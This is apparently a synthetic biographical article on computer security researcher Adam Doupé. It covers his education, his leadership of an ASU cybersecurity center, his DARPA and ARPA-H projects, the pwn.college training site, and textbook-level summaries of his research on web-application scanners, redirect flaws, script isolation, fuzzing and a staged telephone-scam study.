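# Adam Doupé: a career in computer security from UC Santa Barbara to Arizona State University

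## Education, posts and honors

Adam Doupé is a computer security researcher and professor at Arizona State University (ASU), where he directs the Center for Cybersecurity and Trusted Foundations. He builds programs that find flaws in software and measures online and telephone fraud. He has been involved in hacking contests since his undergraduate years, as a player, organizer and teacher.

Six terms from his field need defining first:

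- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend.
- An exploit is an input or program that makes use of a vulnerability.
- A black-box scanner is a tool that tests a web application from outside, by sending requests and reading replies, without seeing its code.
- Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for signs of a flaw.
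- Phishing means imitating a trusted site or sender to make people hand over passwords or other data.
- A capture-the-flag contest is a hacking competition in which teams score by exploiting, and often also defending, prepared programs. The "flag" is a piece of secret data inside the program, and stealing it proves that the team got in.

### From Santa Barbara to Tempe

Doupé traces his interest in security to a high school prank. He read a post about forging the sender's address on an email, then emailed his friends as Santa Claus. He said in ASU News' *ASU cybercrime-fighter helps us compute with confidence* (2025) that he was struck that understanding how the technology worked was enough to make it do something surprising.

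Doupé entered the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2004 and received a bachelor's degree in computer science with honors in 2008. His first proper exposure to computer security was an undergraduate class there taught by Giovanni Vigna. Vigna invited him to the weekly meetings of his hacking club, where students prepared for capture-the-flag contests. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Advanced Automated Web Application Vulnerability Analysis* (2014), Doupé calls Vigna the reason he "became addicted to computer security".

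The CV printed in Doupé's dissertation lists several industry jobs before his doctorate. As an undergraduate he was a mobile product manager at VCEL, founded the website WootWatchers.com, which he ran until 2010, and wrote software for AT&T Government Solutions. He interned at Microsoft in the summer of 2008 and returned there as a full-time developer after finishing a master's degree at Santa Barbara in 2009. Vigna had told him he could "come back for the real thing", meaning a doctorate, and he returned after a year in industry.

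From 2010 to 2014 he worked in SecLab, the computer security laboratory at Santa Barbara. He spent the summer of 2012 as an intern at Microsoft Research under Weidong Cui and the summer of 2013 as a visitor at Stanford, where John C. Mitchell advised him. Santa Barbara's computer science department twice gave him its Outstanding Teaching Assistant Award, for an introductory security course in fall 2008 and an advanced one in fall 2010. He also wrote homework on web vulnerabilities for another professor's security class and ran a three-hour public workshop called "Into the Mind of the Hacker". Vigna chaired his dissertation committee, and the other members were Christopher Kruegel and Ben Hardekopf. In April 2014 they approved his dissertation on finding and preventing flaws in web applications. The dissertation is dated September 2014.

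ASU hired him the same year. Doupé's *Media* page, where he lists press coverage, includes an October 23, 2014 ASU article about organizing that year's ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, one of the main meetings in the field. He was an assistant professor in 2017 and an associate professor by January 2022.

Doupé's home page listed him as "Professor" in August 2026, and as the most recent source it is the one to follow. His *Curriculum Vitae* page still listed him as associate professor in January 2026, and ASU News' *When hackers are no longer human* called him an associate professor on May 4, so he may have been promoted over the summer. University pages that list him as associate professor are a poor guide because they go out of date. For example, the Center for Cybersecurity and Trusted Foundations' *About* page lists his colleague Tiffany Bao as an assistant professor,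 while the Advanced Capabilities for National Security Institute lists her as an associate professor.

### The Santa Barbara connection

In his dissertation, Doupé thanks SecLab members including a "Yan" and a "Fish". Both followed him to Arizona and co-wrote much of his later work.

Yan Shoshitaishvili earned his first degree at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to SoS-VO's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, and his doctorate at Santa Barbara, in the same laboratory under Kruegel and Vigna. He interviewed at ASU in 2017. In *Fixing the finding of faults* (2022), from the Ira A. Fulton Schools of Engineering, he recalled finding a strong security team already in place and learning from Doupé that there was a plan. Ruoyu Wang, who goes by Fish, earned a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2013 before coming to Santa Barbara, according to the Internet Society's *Fish Wang*.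 Wang and Shoshitaishvili started angr, an open-source framework for analyzing programs when only the machine code is available. Doupé, Shoshitaishvili and Wang all play for Shellphish, the hacking team that began at Santa Barbara.

The other two close colleagues, Tiffany Bao and Gail-Joon Ahn, come from elsewhere. Bao earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Ahn is of an older generation and was already a doctoral student in 1999, when he gave a conference talk on role-based access control, which grants permissions by job rather than person by person. ASU News reported in March 2026 that the Association for Computing Machinery had since made him a fellow.

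Doupé and these four jointly direct SEFCOM, the Laboratory of Security Engineering for Future Computing. They also hold the center's top posts. Shoshitaishvili is its associate director for workforce development, Bao for research acceleration and Wang for impact, and Ahn is senior advisor. Doupé and Shoshitaishvili also host *CTF Radiooo*, a weekly podcast about capture-the-flag contests. Three of the five learned computer security in the same laboratory, and they have kept its practice of treating contests as serious training.

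### The center

In January 2022, ASU's Global Security Initiative, an umbrella organization for defense and security research founded in 2015, merged two of its units and put Doupé in charge of the new center. The Center for Cybersecurity and Digital Forensics, where he had been associate director, brought a $30 million research portfolio, and the Cybersecurity Education Consortium brought ties to Arizona school districts and experience teaching middle and high school students. In ASU News' *Fortifying the foundations of cybersecurity*, Doupé said the new center's purpose was to keep users and their data safe through research, education and entrepreneurship. He also argued that teaching both uses research ideas and produces them, which was the argument for merging the units.

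In February 2026 ASU turned the center's parent organization, the Global Security Initiative, into the Advanced Capabilities for National Security Institute and kept Nadya Bliss as executive director, according to ASU News' *A new chapter in national security research at ASU* (2026). The institute lists the center as one of its three centers. Doupé's website still used the initiative's old name in August 2026.

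The center reports that it spent $11 million on research in fiscal year 2025 and has 11 affiliated faculty. Its industrial partners include PayPal, Google, Samsung, Microsoft and IBM. Doupé says the center can recruit psychologists as easily as engineers because it does not belong to any single school of the university. He thinks it needs psychologists because a technically perfect defense fails if its users make predictable mistakes.

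Its most important sponsor is DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. Doupé counted eight DARPA projects when ASU News interviewed him in January 2025. Several deal with software that people still depend on but no longer have the source code for. In the Assured Micropatching program, described on the center's *Research* page, the ASU team translates machine code into a readable form, repairs a small segment, translates that segment back and fits it into the running software. Another Defense Department project is a system that analyzes programs automatically and requests human help, not necessarily from experts, when it cannot continue. Bao leads the ASU team, which includes Doupé, in a third project on computers that control machinery such as motors and valves. ASU receives $8 million for it, according to ASU News' *ASU team creates fast tools to secure cyberphysical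 systems* (2024).

### HARDEN and emergent execution

Doupé leads ASU's work in DARPA's HARDEN program (Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines). *HARDENing against cyber attacks*, an article on the award, puts it at $3.7 million and names him as principal investigator.

In "emergent execution", an attacker who controls a system's input can chain its features together until they behave like a small computer that runs the attacker's program. Each feature works as its designers intended and is harmless alone. The attack therefore may not depend on any single programming mistake, such as a missing check, as hacking is usually thought to do.

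Suppose the part of a system that loads files can copy a value from one place in memory to another, add two numbers, and repeat a step until a counter runs out. It needs all three abilities to load files, but together they go a long way toward general computation. A carefully built file can therefore serve as a program that the loader executes. Hackers call such accidental computers "weird machines". DARPA (2022) compares them to the curved ceiling of the old House chamber. According to legend, John Quincy Adams used it to eavesdrop, placing his desk where the curve carried his opponents' whispers to him.

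DARPA is particularly concerned about the software that runs while a computer starts up. Attackers target it because the machine's protections are not yet on and everything that loads afterward has to trust it. In October 2022, the agency announced the teams for a 48-month program with two 18-month phases and one 12-month phase. The nine teams included ASU, Intel and Doupé's former university, UC Santa Barbara. Two other groups, the company Cromulence and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, act as attackers to test the defenses.

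The ASU team plans to develop a common language for describing the capabilities of a system that matter for emergent execution, such as what it can copy and under whose control. Automated reasoning tools would then search these descriptions for dangerous combinations, so that developers can remove them before an attacker finds them. The language matters a great deal because a reasoning tool can combine only the capabilities in its description, and weird machines arise from behavior that nobody thought worth recording. DARPA presumably wanted experienced hackers in the program, as well as specialists in formal proof, because hackers have a feel for which innocent features are worth describing.

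### Medical devices

The center has more recently begun working on health care. In September 2023 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which does for medicine roughly what DARPA does for defense, awarded the center $10 million for a project called RxCRS. The award was one of six, worth up to $50 million together, that ARPA-H made for the security of health data and equipment.

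Doupé explains well why hospitals are a special case. Updating a medical device may mean testing and certifying it again, so a hospital with a working machine has good reason not to follow security experts' longstanding advice to install updates promptly. As a result, old flaws remain long after engineers know how to fix them.

Accounts of what RxCRS will do differ in ambition. *Assessing critical vulnerabilities in health care software* promises a system that copes with old programs, searches them for vulnerabilities automatically and writes patches to suit the health care field. ARPA-H's own summary, *RxCRS*, lists more modest goals, which are to give existing tools for analyzing machine code better input, make their results more reliable, and cut the effort and cost of finding and fixing flaws in older devices. The modest version is easier to believe, and it would still be useful, since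 an unreliable patch to a medical device could hurt someone.

### pwn.college

The center's best-known teaching project is pwn.college, a free website launched in 2018 where people learn to break into programs by practicing. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a system. ASU's own articles differ on who created the site. ASU News' *DEF CON Academy looks to serve, build community* (2024) credits Shoshitaishvili, working with his doctoral student Connor Nelson, while ASU News' *New ASU institute to create national cybersecurity hub* (2024) adds Doupé as a third creator. Nelson wrote his dissertation on the platform. Shoshitaishvili and Nelson probably built most of it, with Doupé probably involved from early on.

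Its method responds to a complaint Doupé has about his own education. When he studied security, he says, a class might cover one type of vulnerability and give at most one assignment on it. Mathematics students, by contrast, practice the quadratic formula on many problems until they understand it. Security students need at least as much repetition, because an exploit with a single wrong bit does nothing.

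Capture-the-flag contests provide plenty of practice, but they make a bad course. Nelson objects that the topics are scattered. A beginner who is just starting to master one technique finds that the next contest covers something else. Contests can also mean cramming for 48 hours over a weekend. Shoshitaishvili describes the old difficulty curve as "basically vertical".

Like the contest, pwn.college gives students programs to break into, and it groups them by concept in modules that build on one another. The center's *Education* page lists modules on misusing ordinary programs, reading machine code, corrupting a program's memory, and sandboxes, which are meant to contain a program even after someone has broken it. Students who complete enough of the more than 1,000 challenges earn colored belts, as in a martial art, and the makers hand these out in person. When the pandemic closed the campus,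 Nelson argued for streaming lectures on Twitch and running the class community on Discord, where hackers already were. *The next generation of cybersecurity pros drills in the dojo* (2024), from the Ira A. Fulton Schools of Engineering, describes how this approach was chosen over Zoom.

Two of ASU's undergraduate security courses use the material. The team has also condensed semester-long courses into workshops of two or three weeks for Defense Department employees. By the center's count, more than 30,000 people from 100 countries have taken part since 2018, though that count doesn't show how many reached the advanced levels.

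DEF CON Academy, one of two newer ventures built on the platform, brings it to DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where newcomers can easily spend three days watching experts and learn very little. At the Academy they use a laptop to try, for example, a simple buffer overflow, which means giving a program more data than it has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites neighboring memory. The first Academy, in August 2025, drew an estimated 2,500 people, according to the Ira A. Fulton Schools of Engineering's *Teaching the world to hack (for good)*, and more than 20 ASU students helped them.

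The American Cybersecurity Education Institute is the more formal of the two. ASU set it up in 2024 with a two-year, $4.5 million DARPA grant. Shoshitaishvili directs it, and Doupé, Wang and Bao are associate directors. Its work includes a master's degree in hands-on offensive security, which ASU planned to open to students in the 2025–26 academic year. Other universities may use the degree's curriculum. The institute's other programs offer what a website cannot provide alone. The institute acknowledges in *Enlightening cybersecurity* that a person can finish the curriculum and still not know how to approach an unfamiliar problem, so it pairs successful learners with mentors from competitive hacking teams. It also runs research internships for high school and college students and arranges visits for teachers who want to see the method in use. Dakota State University was the founding partner.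 The institute's *Partners* page now lists 20 academic partners besides ASU, from Carnegie Mellon to a community college in Michigan.

### Honors and service

Doupé's main personal honors all date from 2017. The National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty, worth $416,585 over five years. The project was to build a better black-box scanner, an idea that came from his work as a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. He had noticed that as he clicked through a web application, he was guessing how its programmers had written the code. According to ASU Now's *ASU engineer Adam Doupé looks to safeguard personal data*, he planned to automate this guessing with inductive programming, a branch of machine learning that constructs a program to fit examples of behavior. A scanner could use it to reconstruct an application's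 hidden code from its replies, then look for vulnerabilities in the reconstruction. ASU's engineering schools also named him best teacher and outstanding assistant professor that year, according to his Arizona State University profile.

Doupé has taken on increasingly senior roles in organizing computer security conferences. The earliest on his *Service* page is co-chair for posters at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2015. He chaired the web security track of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2021 and was associate chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. He was program co-chair of WOOT, the USENIX conference on offensive technologies, in 2024, and program chair of the Hot Topics in the Science of Security symposium in 2025. He was also an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* from 2020 to 2024, and reviewed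 papers on ten program committees in 2019 and nine in 2020.

In 2026 he and Shoshitaishvili launched the Conference of Synthetic Security Research (SynSec), scheduled for October 22 and 23 in Scottsdale. Papers in its main track must have an AI system as first author and state what the humans contributed. A committee of AI reviewers judges the submissions, and a "shadow" committee of human experts reads the same papers so that the organizers can compare the two sets of verdicts.

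## Doctoral research on finding flaws in web applications

In his doctoral research, Doupé built tools that automatically find flaws in web applications, and then one that prevents a common kind of flaw. His dissertation presents four studies, which he and his co-authors first published between 2010 and 2013.

A web application is a program that runs on a server and writes a page in reply to each request, usually with data from a database. Many of its flaws arise because it pastes a user's input into text that another program interprets. In SQL injection, that text is a database command. A site might look up a user by pasting the name from a form between two quotation marks in the command. An attacker who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command.

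In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a web page, for example by posting it as a comment, and visitors' browsers run it as if it came from the site's owner. The script can steal the cookie that keeps a visitor logged in, or make a bank transfer in the visitor's name.

Logic flaws are harder to find automatically. The code runs as written but allows something the developer did not intend, such as reusing one coupon until the price reaches zero. What counts as a flaw also depends on the site. Letting strangers edit pages is central to Wikipedia but would be a serious flaw on a bank's site.

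### Why scanners missed half the flaws

By 2010, vendors were selling black-box scanners as "point-and-click" replacements for human testers, and the payment card industry's security standard required their use. Several evaluations had shown that scanners miss flaws, but few explained why.

For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) ran eleven scanners against WackoPicko, a working photo-sharing site they had built with 16 deliberate vulnerabilities. Users can upload pictures, comment on them and buy high-quality copies through a shopping cart. Eight of the scanners were commercial, with list prices of up to $32,500, and three were open source.

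Each scanner ran in three modes. In the first, it received only the site's address, and in the second, also a way to log in. In the third, a tester led it through the site by hand, visiting every vulnerable page, uploading a picture, buying one and applying a coupon. Even with this help, the scanners together found only eight of the 16 flaws. A group of students with average security skills found all but one.

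The scanners did best when anyone could open the vulnerable page and the reply showed that the attack had worked. All eleven found the cross-site scripting flaw in the search box and the SQL injection flaw in the login form, though some needed help. Only Burp found a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server. The other scanners missed it because those commands produced no visible output, but Burp sent a command that takes a long time to finish and measured the delay.

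Many of the failures came earlier, during crawling, when a scanner follows links and fills in forms to reach the site's pages. Two scanners did not recognize a multi-line text box as a form field, so they could not post in the guestbook. Another left one required field blank while it attacked the other. No scanner uploaded a picture unaided. Five created user accounts, but only one used an account to reach the vulnerable pages behind the login. Grendel-Scan ran out of memory following a calendar in which every day linked to the next. Doupé and colleagues concluded that crawling matters as much as attacking, because a scanner cannot find a flaw on a page it never reaches.

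Some scanners reached a flaw but did not report it. NTOSpider logged in as the administrator with the username "admin" and the password "admin", but did not report the weak password. Webinspect put a working script in a comment on a picture and did not report that flaw either.

More expensive scanners did not reliably perform better. Burp, at £125, earned as many points as Webinspect, which cost at least $6,000 and raised more than 200 false alarms in every mode. The ranking deserves little weight, though, because it rests on one site and on points that the researchers assigned by judgment. One of the eight flaws that every scanner missed was also an unfair test, because it appeared only after an administrator logged in and the testers had not given the scanners an administrator's password. The explanations for the failures are more reliable, because the researchers could check which requests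 each scanner had sent.

### Tracking an application's state

Doupé thought the biggest problem was that scanners treated an application as a fixed set of pages. A page's contents depend on the application's state, which means anything that affects how the server's code runs, such as whether the user is logged in or what is in the cart. A scanner that clicks "log out" early may see only what logged-out users can see for the rest of its run. State also interferes with attacks. If a scanner tries 50 inputs on a login form and the third one logs it in, the other 47 no longer test the same code.

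*Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) presents a scanner that works out a web application's states from outside. It relies on the observation that if the same request produces a different page the second time, some request in between must have changed the state.

The scanner has to determine when two pages are different. It ignores their text and compares their links and forms, because these determine what a user can do next. It treats pages with similar links as the same page, so an endless calendar counts as one page. The scanner also sends its requests one at a time, as a person would, since parallel requests would make it impossible to tell which one had changed the application's state.

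Suppose it explores a small shop that sells lamps:

| Step | Request | Links and forms on the page | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open home page | About, Log in | State A |
| 2 | Open About page | Home, Log in | No evidence of change |
| 3 | Log in | Home, Cart | No evidence of change |
| 4 | Open home page | About, Cart, Log out | Differs from step 1: state B |
| 5 | Open cart | Home, Add lamp | Still B |
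| 6 | Add lamp | Home, Cart | No evidence of change |
| 7 | Open cart | Home, Add lamp, Buy | Differs from step 5: state C |
| 8 | Open home page | About, Cart, Log out | Still C |
| 9 | Log out | Home | No evidence of change |
| 10 | Open home page | About, Log in | Differs from step 8: state D |

At step 4, either opening the About page or logging in could have caused the change. The scanner gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

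score = 1 − (1 − (t + 1)/(n + 1))² + b/(d + 1)

Here n is how many times the scanner has made the request, t is how many times the request changed the state, and d is how many other requests came between it and the discovery. The bonus b is 0.2 for a POST request, which usually submits a form, and 0.1 for a GET request, which usually fetches a page. Logging in scores 0.95 and opening the About page scores 0.80, so the scanner correctly picks the login. The scanner can pick the wrong request, but further requests tend to correct the mistake. After nine visits to the About page with no change of state, the first part of that page's score falls from 0.75 to 0.19.

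The scanner then merges states that are really the same. It draws a graph with a line between any two states that must differ, either because the same request produced a different page in each or because they have no page in common. It colors the graph so that no line joins two states of the same color, then treats all states of the same color as one state.

In the shop, A and D look identical because both show the home page that logged-out visitors see. But when the scanner logs in again from D, it finds the lamp still in the cart, whereas logging in from A led to an empty cart, so A and D must be different states. The scanner adds a line between them and colors the graph again, repeating this until it finds no more conflicts.

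The scanner uses the finished map to guide its fuzzing. After each test of a request that can change the state, it checks whether the state has changed and, if so, looks for a series of requests that leads back to the earlier state. If there is none, as after buying the lamp, the scanner resets the whole application to its starting point and replays the earlier requests.

The researchers compared their scanner with two others, w3af and skipfish, on eight applications. The table shows how much more of each application's code the scanners ran than wget did. Wget is a simple program that downloads every page it can reach by following links.

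| Application | State-aware scanner | w3af | skipfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| phpBB 2 | 38% | 1% | 5% |
| phpBB 3 | 115% | 16% | 60% |
| SCARF | 67% | 22% | 56% |
| Vanilla Forums | 31% | 1% | −2% |
| WackoPicko 2 | 242% | 101% | 195% |
| WordPress 2 | 14% | 12% | −18% |
| WordPress 3 | 10% | 9% | 4% |

The comparison with w3af is the most informative because the new scanner used w3af's attack modules and differed mainly in how it crawled. Its lead was at most 2 percentage points on Gallery and the two versions of WordPress, which the scanners could use without an account, and 30 to 141 points on the five applications that required a login. This is what one would expect if tracking state caused the improvement, but part of the lead came from the new scanner's ability to log back in. The other scanners could not accept a username and password, so the testers gave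 them a cookie from a logged-in session, and any scanner that logged itself out could not log back in.

The gain in flaws found was smaller. The state-aware scanner found nine real vulnerabilities, three of which no other scanner found, and raised one false alarm. W3af found six and raised ten false alarms. Skipfish found 20, but 14 of those came from a single mistake in Vanilla Forums, so it found seven distinct problems. One of the flaws that only the state-aware scanner found was a simple cross-site scripting flaw in SCARF's comment form. W3af had logged itself out before testing that form, and skipfish had skipped it because the page seemed to change at random, when skipfish's own requests were changing it.

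The method needs a private copy of the application because other people's activity would look like changes of state. Even on private copies, the researchers had to remove phpBB's list of recent visitors, which changed with time. The prototype also could not follow links that fetch data without loading a new page, which many modern sites use.

UC Santa Barbara gave the paper its Outstanding Publication Award in Computer Science, according to Doupé's publication list. *EvoCrawl* (Guo, 2023) extended AuthZee, a newer scanner, because it too overlooked changes of state.

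### Code that runs after a redirect

Better crawling does little to help a scanner find logic flaws, because the scanner still cannot tell what the developer intended. In *Fear the EAR* (2011), Doupé, Bryce Boe, Kruegel and Vigna avoided this problem by studying a logic flaw they called "execution after redirect" (EAR), in which the code shows what the developer intended.

A redirect is a reply that tells the browser to go to another page. Developers often use one to turn away a user who lacks permission:

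```
update_topic:
    if the user is not an administrator:
        redirect to the home page
    save the user's changes to the topic
```

In Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building web applications, the redirect does not stop the function, so the server goes on to the last line and saves the changes, no matter who sent them. The code looks safe, and a developer who tests it in a browser sees the home page appear as expected. One developer the researchers contacted replied, "I wasn't aware at all of this problem".

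The usual fix is to add a "return" after the redirect, which ends the function. This fails if the permission check is in a separate helper function, because the "return" ends only the helper and the main function keeps running.

Since the unwanted code often produces no output, the researchers looked for it in the source code. Their detector works in five steps:

1. It maps every order in which the program's statements could run.
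2. It finds each function that issues a redirect, then each function that calls one of those, and so on.
3. It removes some paths that can never occur, such as those that depend on a function returning "true" when it always returns "false" after a redirect.
4. It reports any remaining path on which code that could change the program's data runs after a redirect.
5. It marks the case as vulnerable if that code calls a function with the same name as one of 16 Rails functions that change the database.

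The researchers ran the detector on 18,127 open-source Rails applications from GitHub. It reported 3,944 cases in 1,173 applications (6.5% of the total) and marked 855 of the cases as vulnerable. The researchers checked all 855 by hand and found that 485 were real vulnerabilities, 325 were harmless, and 45 were false reports, in which no code could run after the redirect. About 57% of the cases marked as vulnerable were therefore real vulnerabilities. Doupé's dissertation gives 59.9%, which leaves out the 45 false reports. Some of the real vulnerabilities let ordinary users carry out administrators' actions, and one let people sign up for a conference that was already full.

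Most of the errors came from paths that could not occur in practice. Others came from the fifth step, which looks only at a function's name. A function named "delete" might remove a database record or just an item from a temporary list. The detector can also miss redirects that a program constructs while it is running, although the features that allow this made up less than 0.1% of the function calls in the sample. A hand check of 200 cases the detector had marked as harmless found no vulnerabilities.

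The researchers emailed 624 project owners. Of the 107 who replied, 49 confirmed the problem, and 26 said their project was abandoned or only a demonstration. Counts from GitHub are therefore probably a better measure of how easily developers make this mistake than of how many people it put at risk.

### Separating scripts from pages

Because any detector can overlook a flaw, the last study, *deDacota* (2013), introduced a tool that rewrites an application so that most cross-site scripting attacks fail even if the flaw is still there. Doupé worked on it with Kruegel, Vigna and three Microsoft researchers, Weidong Cui, Mariusz Jakubowski and Marcus Peinado.

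The standard defense is to clean all user input before it reaches a page. Developers must do this on every path through the program, and the right way to clean an input depends on where in the page it will appear. Doupé argues that the underlying mistake is to send code and data together. A web page mixes the owner's scripts with ordinary text, so a browser cannot tell a script the owner wrote from one an attacker posted in a comment.

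Browsers already supported a remedy called Content Security Policy. A site can send the browser a list of approved sources for scripts and forbid any script written directly into the page. The browser then blocks scripts injected into the page, while the site's own scripts still run if they are all in separate files. Older applications had scripts scattered throughout their pages, and moving them by hand to adopt the policy took a great deal of work.

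DeDacota automatically moves scripts out of a web application's pages. It analyzes an application built with Microsoft's ASP.NET framework and approximates every page the application could produce, with a wildcard wherever it cannot determine the text in advance. It then finds the scripts in these approximate pages and changes the application to put each script in a separate file, leaving only a reference in the page.

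The researchers tested it on six open-source applications. Five had known cross-site scripting flaws, and the rewritten versions blocked every attack the researchers wrote against them. The sixth, a history timeline called ChronoZoom, came with 160 automated tests and passed them all after the rewriting. Pages loaded about as quickly as before in the two applications whose speed they measured.

The main difficulty is scripts that the server generates separately for each visitor. A page might greet users with a script that contains their name. If an attacker can replace the name with code, moving the script to an approved file moves the attacker's code there too. When the changing part is quoted text, deDacota encodes it so the browser cannot run it as code. Otherwise, it can only warn the developer.

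deDacota moved 122 scripts in the six applications. Of these, 93 never changed. It could make 18 of the other 29 safe, but 11 remained potentially unsafe. This leaves developers much less to check by hand. In BlogSA.NET, one of the six, they would have to inspect three places where the program writes output, compared with 407 under earlier methods that relied on manual labeling.

DeDacota does not address flaws in scripts that handle input unsafely in the browser. The prototype also left out scripts attached to individual page elements, such as the code that runs when a user clicks a button. It assumes that no loop in the program writes the tags that begin or end a script. This was true of all six applications, but the researchers did not prove that the rewriting is always correct.

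In the dissertation's conclusion, Doupé argues that finding flaws early gives the best return because they are cheaper to fix then. He also expects the field to move toward applications that are "secure by construction", built with designs, languages or frameworks that rule out whole classes of flaws.

The redirect study, which also compared nine web frameworks, provides some of the best evidence for this. In four of them, including Rails, code keeps running after a redirect by default. In Django and ASP.NET MVC, a redirect takes effect only when the function returns it, which ends the function. Developers who use those two frameworks as intended cannot make the mistake, so they need no detector for it. Doupé and his colleagues proposed a similar safeguard to the Rails developers, but making it the default would have broken existing applications that rely on the old behavior.

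## Research at Arizona State on web flaws and fraud

At ASU, Doupé kept looking for flaws in web applications and began to study fraud, in which the attacker targets a person instead of a program. He co-authored the studies below, which other researchers led.

### Making web flaws look like crashes

Black-box scanners, such as the ones Doupé studied and built as a doctoral student, have two weaknesses that better crawling cannot fix. They attack with a fixed list of inputs written by experts, so they miss any flaw that requires a different input. They also have to guess from a site's reply whether an attack worked. An error page could mean the attack broke a database command or the site has an unrelated bug.

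Fuzzing generates its inputs at random, so it needs no fixed list. In *Toss a Fault to Your Witcher*, Trickel, Pagani and colleagues (2023) adapted fuzzing to web applications. Doupé is the last of the paper's ten authors. He and Shoshitaishvili co-chaired the committee for Trickel's dissertation, *Attacking Computer Security from the Perspective of Educators, Users, and Analysts* (2023), which includes this work.

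Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes. When a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, the operating system sends it a signal called a segmentation fault, and the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. SQL injection normally causes no such crash, because the database, often a separate program, returns an error message and the web application keeps running. Command injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a command to the server's operating system, normally doesn't cause one either. A fuzzer could trigger either flaw many times without detecting it.

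Witcher, the team's tool, turns these errors into crashes. Suppose a site looks up a record by adding the user's input to the end of this command:

```
SELECT ID from tbl where ID=
```

If the fuzzer sends `1'`, the stray quotation mark breaks the command's grammar and the database returns a syntax error. In a safe application, users cannot change the grammar of a command, so the error is strong evidence that the input is being treated as code. Witcher monitors the database's responses and triggers a segmentation fault whenever one contains a syntax error. For operating system commands, it uses a copy of dash, the program that interprets such commands on most Linux systems, in which the researchers changed three lines.

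With this trick, an input only has to break a command, which random characters do easily, rather than be a working attack. However, some of the flaws Witcher reports may be harmless. If a site accepts only one character, for example, an attacker can break the command but has no room to add another command. The researchers therefore checked every report by hand.

A web server rejects anything that isn't a valid request, so Witcher puts the fuzzer's random output into properly formed requests. It first explores the site in a real browser, clicking and filling in forms, to collect page addresses and the names of the values each page accepts.

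It also records code coverage, which is the parts of the program that have run. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations. Coverage is awkward to measure in languages such as PHP, where another program, the interpreter, runs the application. Measuring the interpreter's code produces mostly noise. On a simple page with six possible paths, a standard fuzzer counted more than a thousand. Witcher adds one to five lines to the interpreter so that it records the application's path instead. The change works for any application in that language, even without its source code.

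Trickel and colleagues give the example of a page for adding pets to a database. Its developer has removed the page's option to update a pet but left the code for it on the server. A black-box scanner finds no sign of this code. Witcher changes values at random and eventually turns `act=a` (add) into `act=u` (update). The coverage record shows that new code has run, so Witcher keeps that input and varies the rest of it until the update command breaks.

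The researchers tested Witcher on 18 web applications, including the software in several home routers. It found 23 of 36 known vulnerabilities and 67 new ones, 43 of which were in a single hospital management program. Witcher found nothing new in the latest versions of four applications, including WordPress and phpBB, so the total reflects flaws in neglected software more than flaws in the web's most popular programs.

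On nine PHP applications, Witcher found 70 vulnerabilities and the commercial scanner Burp found 17. Burp found only one more when the researchers gave it all the requests that Witcher's crawler had collected, so crawling does not explain the gap. Without the hospital program, Witcher still found 27 vulnerabilities to Burp's 4. But Burp can test a site over the internet, while Witcher needs a copy of the application running on a modified interpreter, so it is suited to people checking software they can run themselves.

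Witcher still has the crawling problem that Doupé described in 2010. Eight of the 13 known flaws it missed were on pages its crawler never reached, some because the application first required a series of steps, such as choosing a patient. Witcher also tests one page at a time and does not track the application's state. WackoPicko, the photo-sharing site from the 2010 study, was the only one of the nine applications on which two rival tools, Black Widow and WebFuzz, reached more code than Witcher. They got further into the site's shopping cart because they moved between pages as they tested.

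Witcher does not look for cross-site scripting, because browsers tolerate badly formed pages and so give no clear error to detect. Doupé later worked on cross-site scripting with two of Black Widow's creators in *Spider-Scents* (2024). SEFCOM released Witcher's source code, and Dharmaadi, Pham and colleagues list Witcher among the widely used tools for finding SQL injection.

### A scam call to 3,000 colleagues

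Better software does little to protect people who give their data to scam callers. To learn what makes such calls convincing, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) staged a telephone scam on ASU staff and faculty, described in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*. Huahong Tu led the study, and Doupé is the second of its four authors. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium.

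The researchers reviewed more than 150 real scams and chose seven features to vary. Testing every combination would have taken 384 groups, so they wrote ten versions of the call and randomly assigned 300 work phone numbers to each. In the standard version, the phone displayed a Washington, DC, number and no name. A synthesized male voice with an American accent claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and threatened a lawsuit. Five versions each changed one feature of this call, and a sixth changed two by using a human voice with an Indian accent. The other three claimed to come from the university and concerned the recipient's pay. ASU's human resources department objected to the use of its name, so the researchers invented a "W-2 Administration", named after a US tax form.

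Each recording asked the listener to press 1, then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. Over one workweek in March 2017, 256 people pressed 1 and 148 entered at least one digit. The researchers excluded 37 people who said afterward that the scam had not convinced them, and counted the remaining 111, or 3.7% of those called, as "possibly tricked". The rate would be higher among people who picked up, because most calls went to voicemail.

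The table shows the share of people who may have been tricked. With seven comparisons, one could easily look important by chance, so the researchers used a stricter test of statistical significance.

| Feature | Less effective | More effective | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed caller | IRS, 0.5% | University, 6.5% | Yes |
| Area code | Washington, 0.7% | Toll-free, 4.0% | Yes |
| Voice | Male, 0.7% | Female, 3.3% | No |
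| Name on display | None, 7.0% | "W-2 Administration", 10.3% | No |
| Speech | Synthesized, 0.7% | Human, 2.0% | No |
| Accent | Indian, 1.0% | American, 2.0% | No |
| Motive | Reward, 3.2% | Fear, 3.8% | No |

The university calls also came from a local number, which could explain part of the difference in the first comparison. But when the IRS threat came from a local number, it tricked only 2%, while the university's threat to withhold pay tricked 7%. The claimed caller and the story therefore seem to matter more than the area code.

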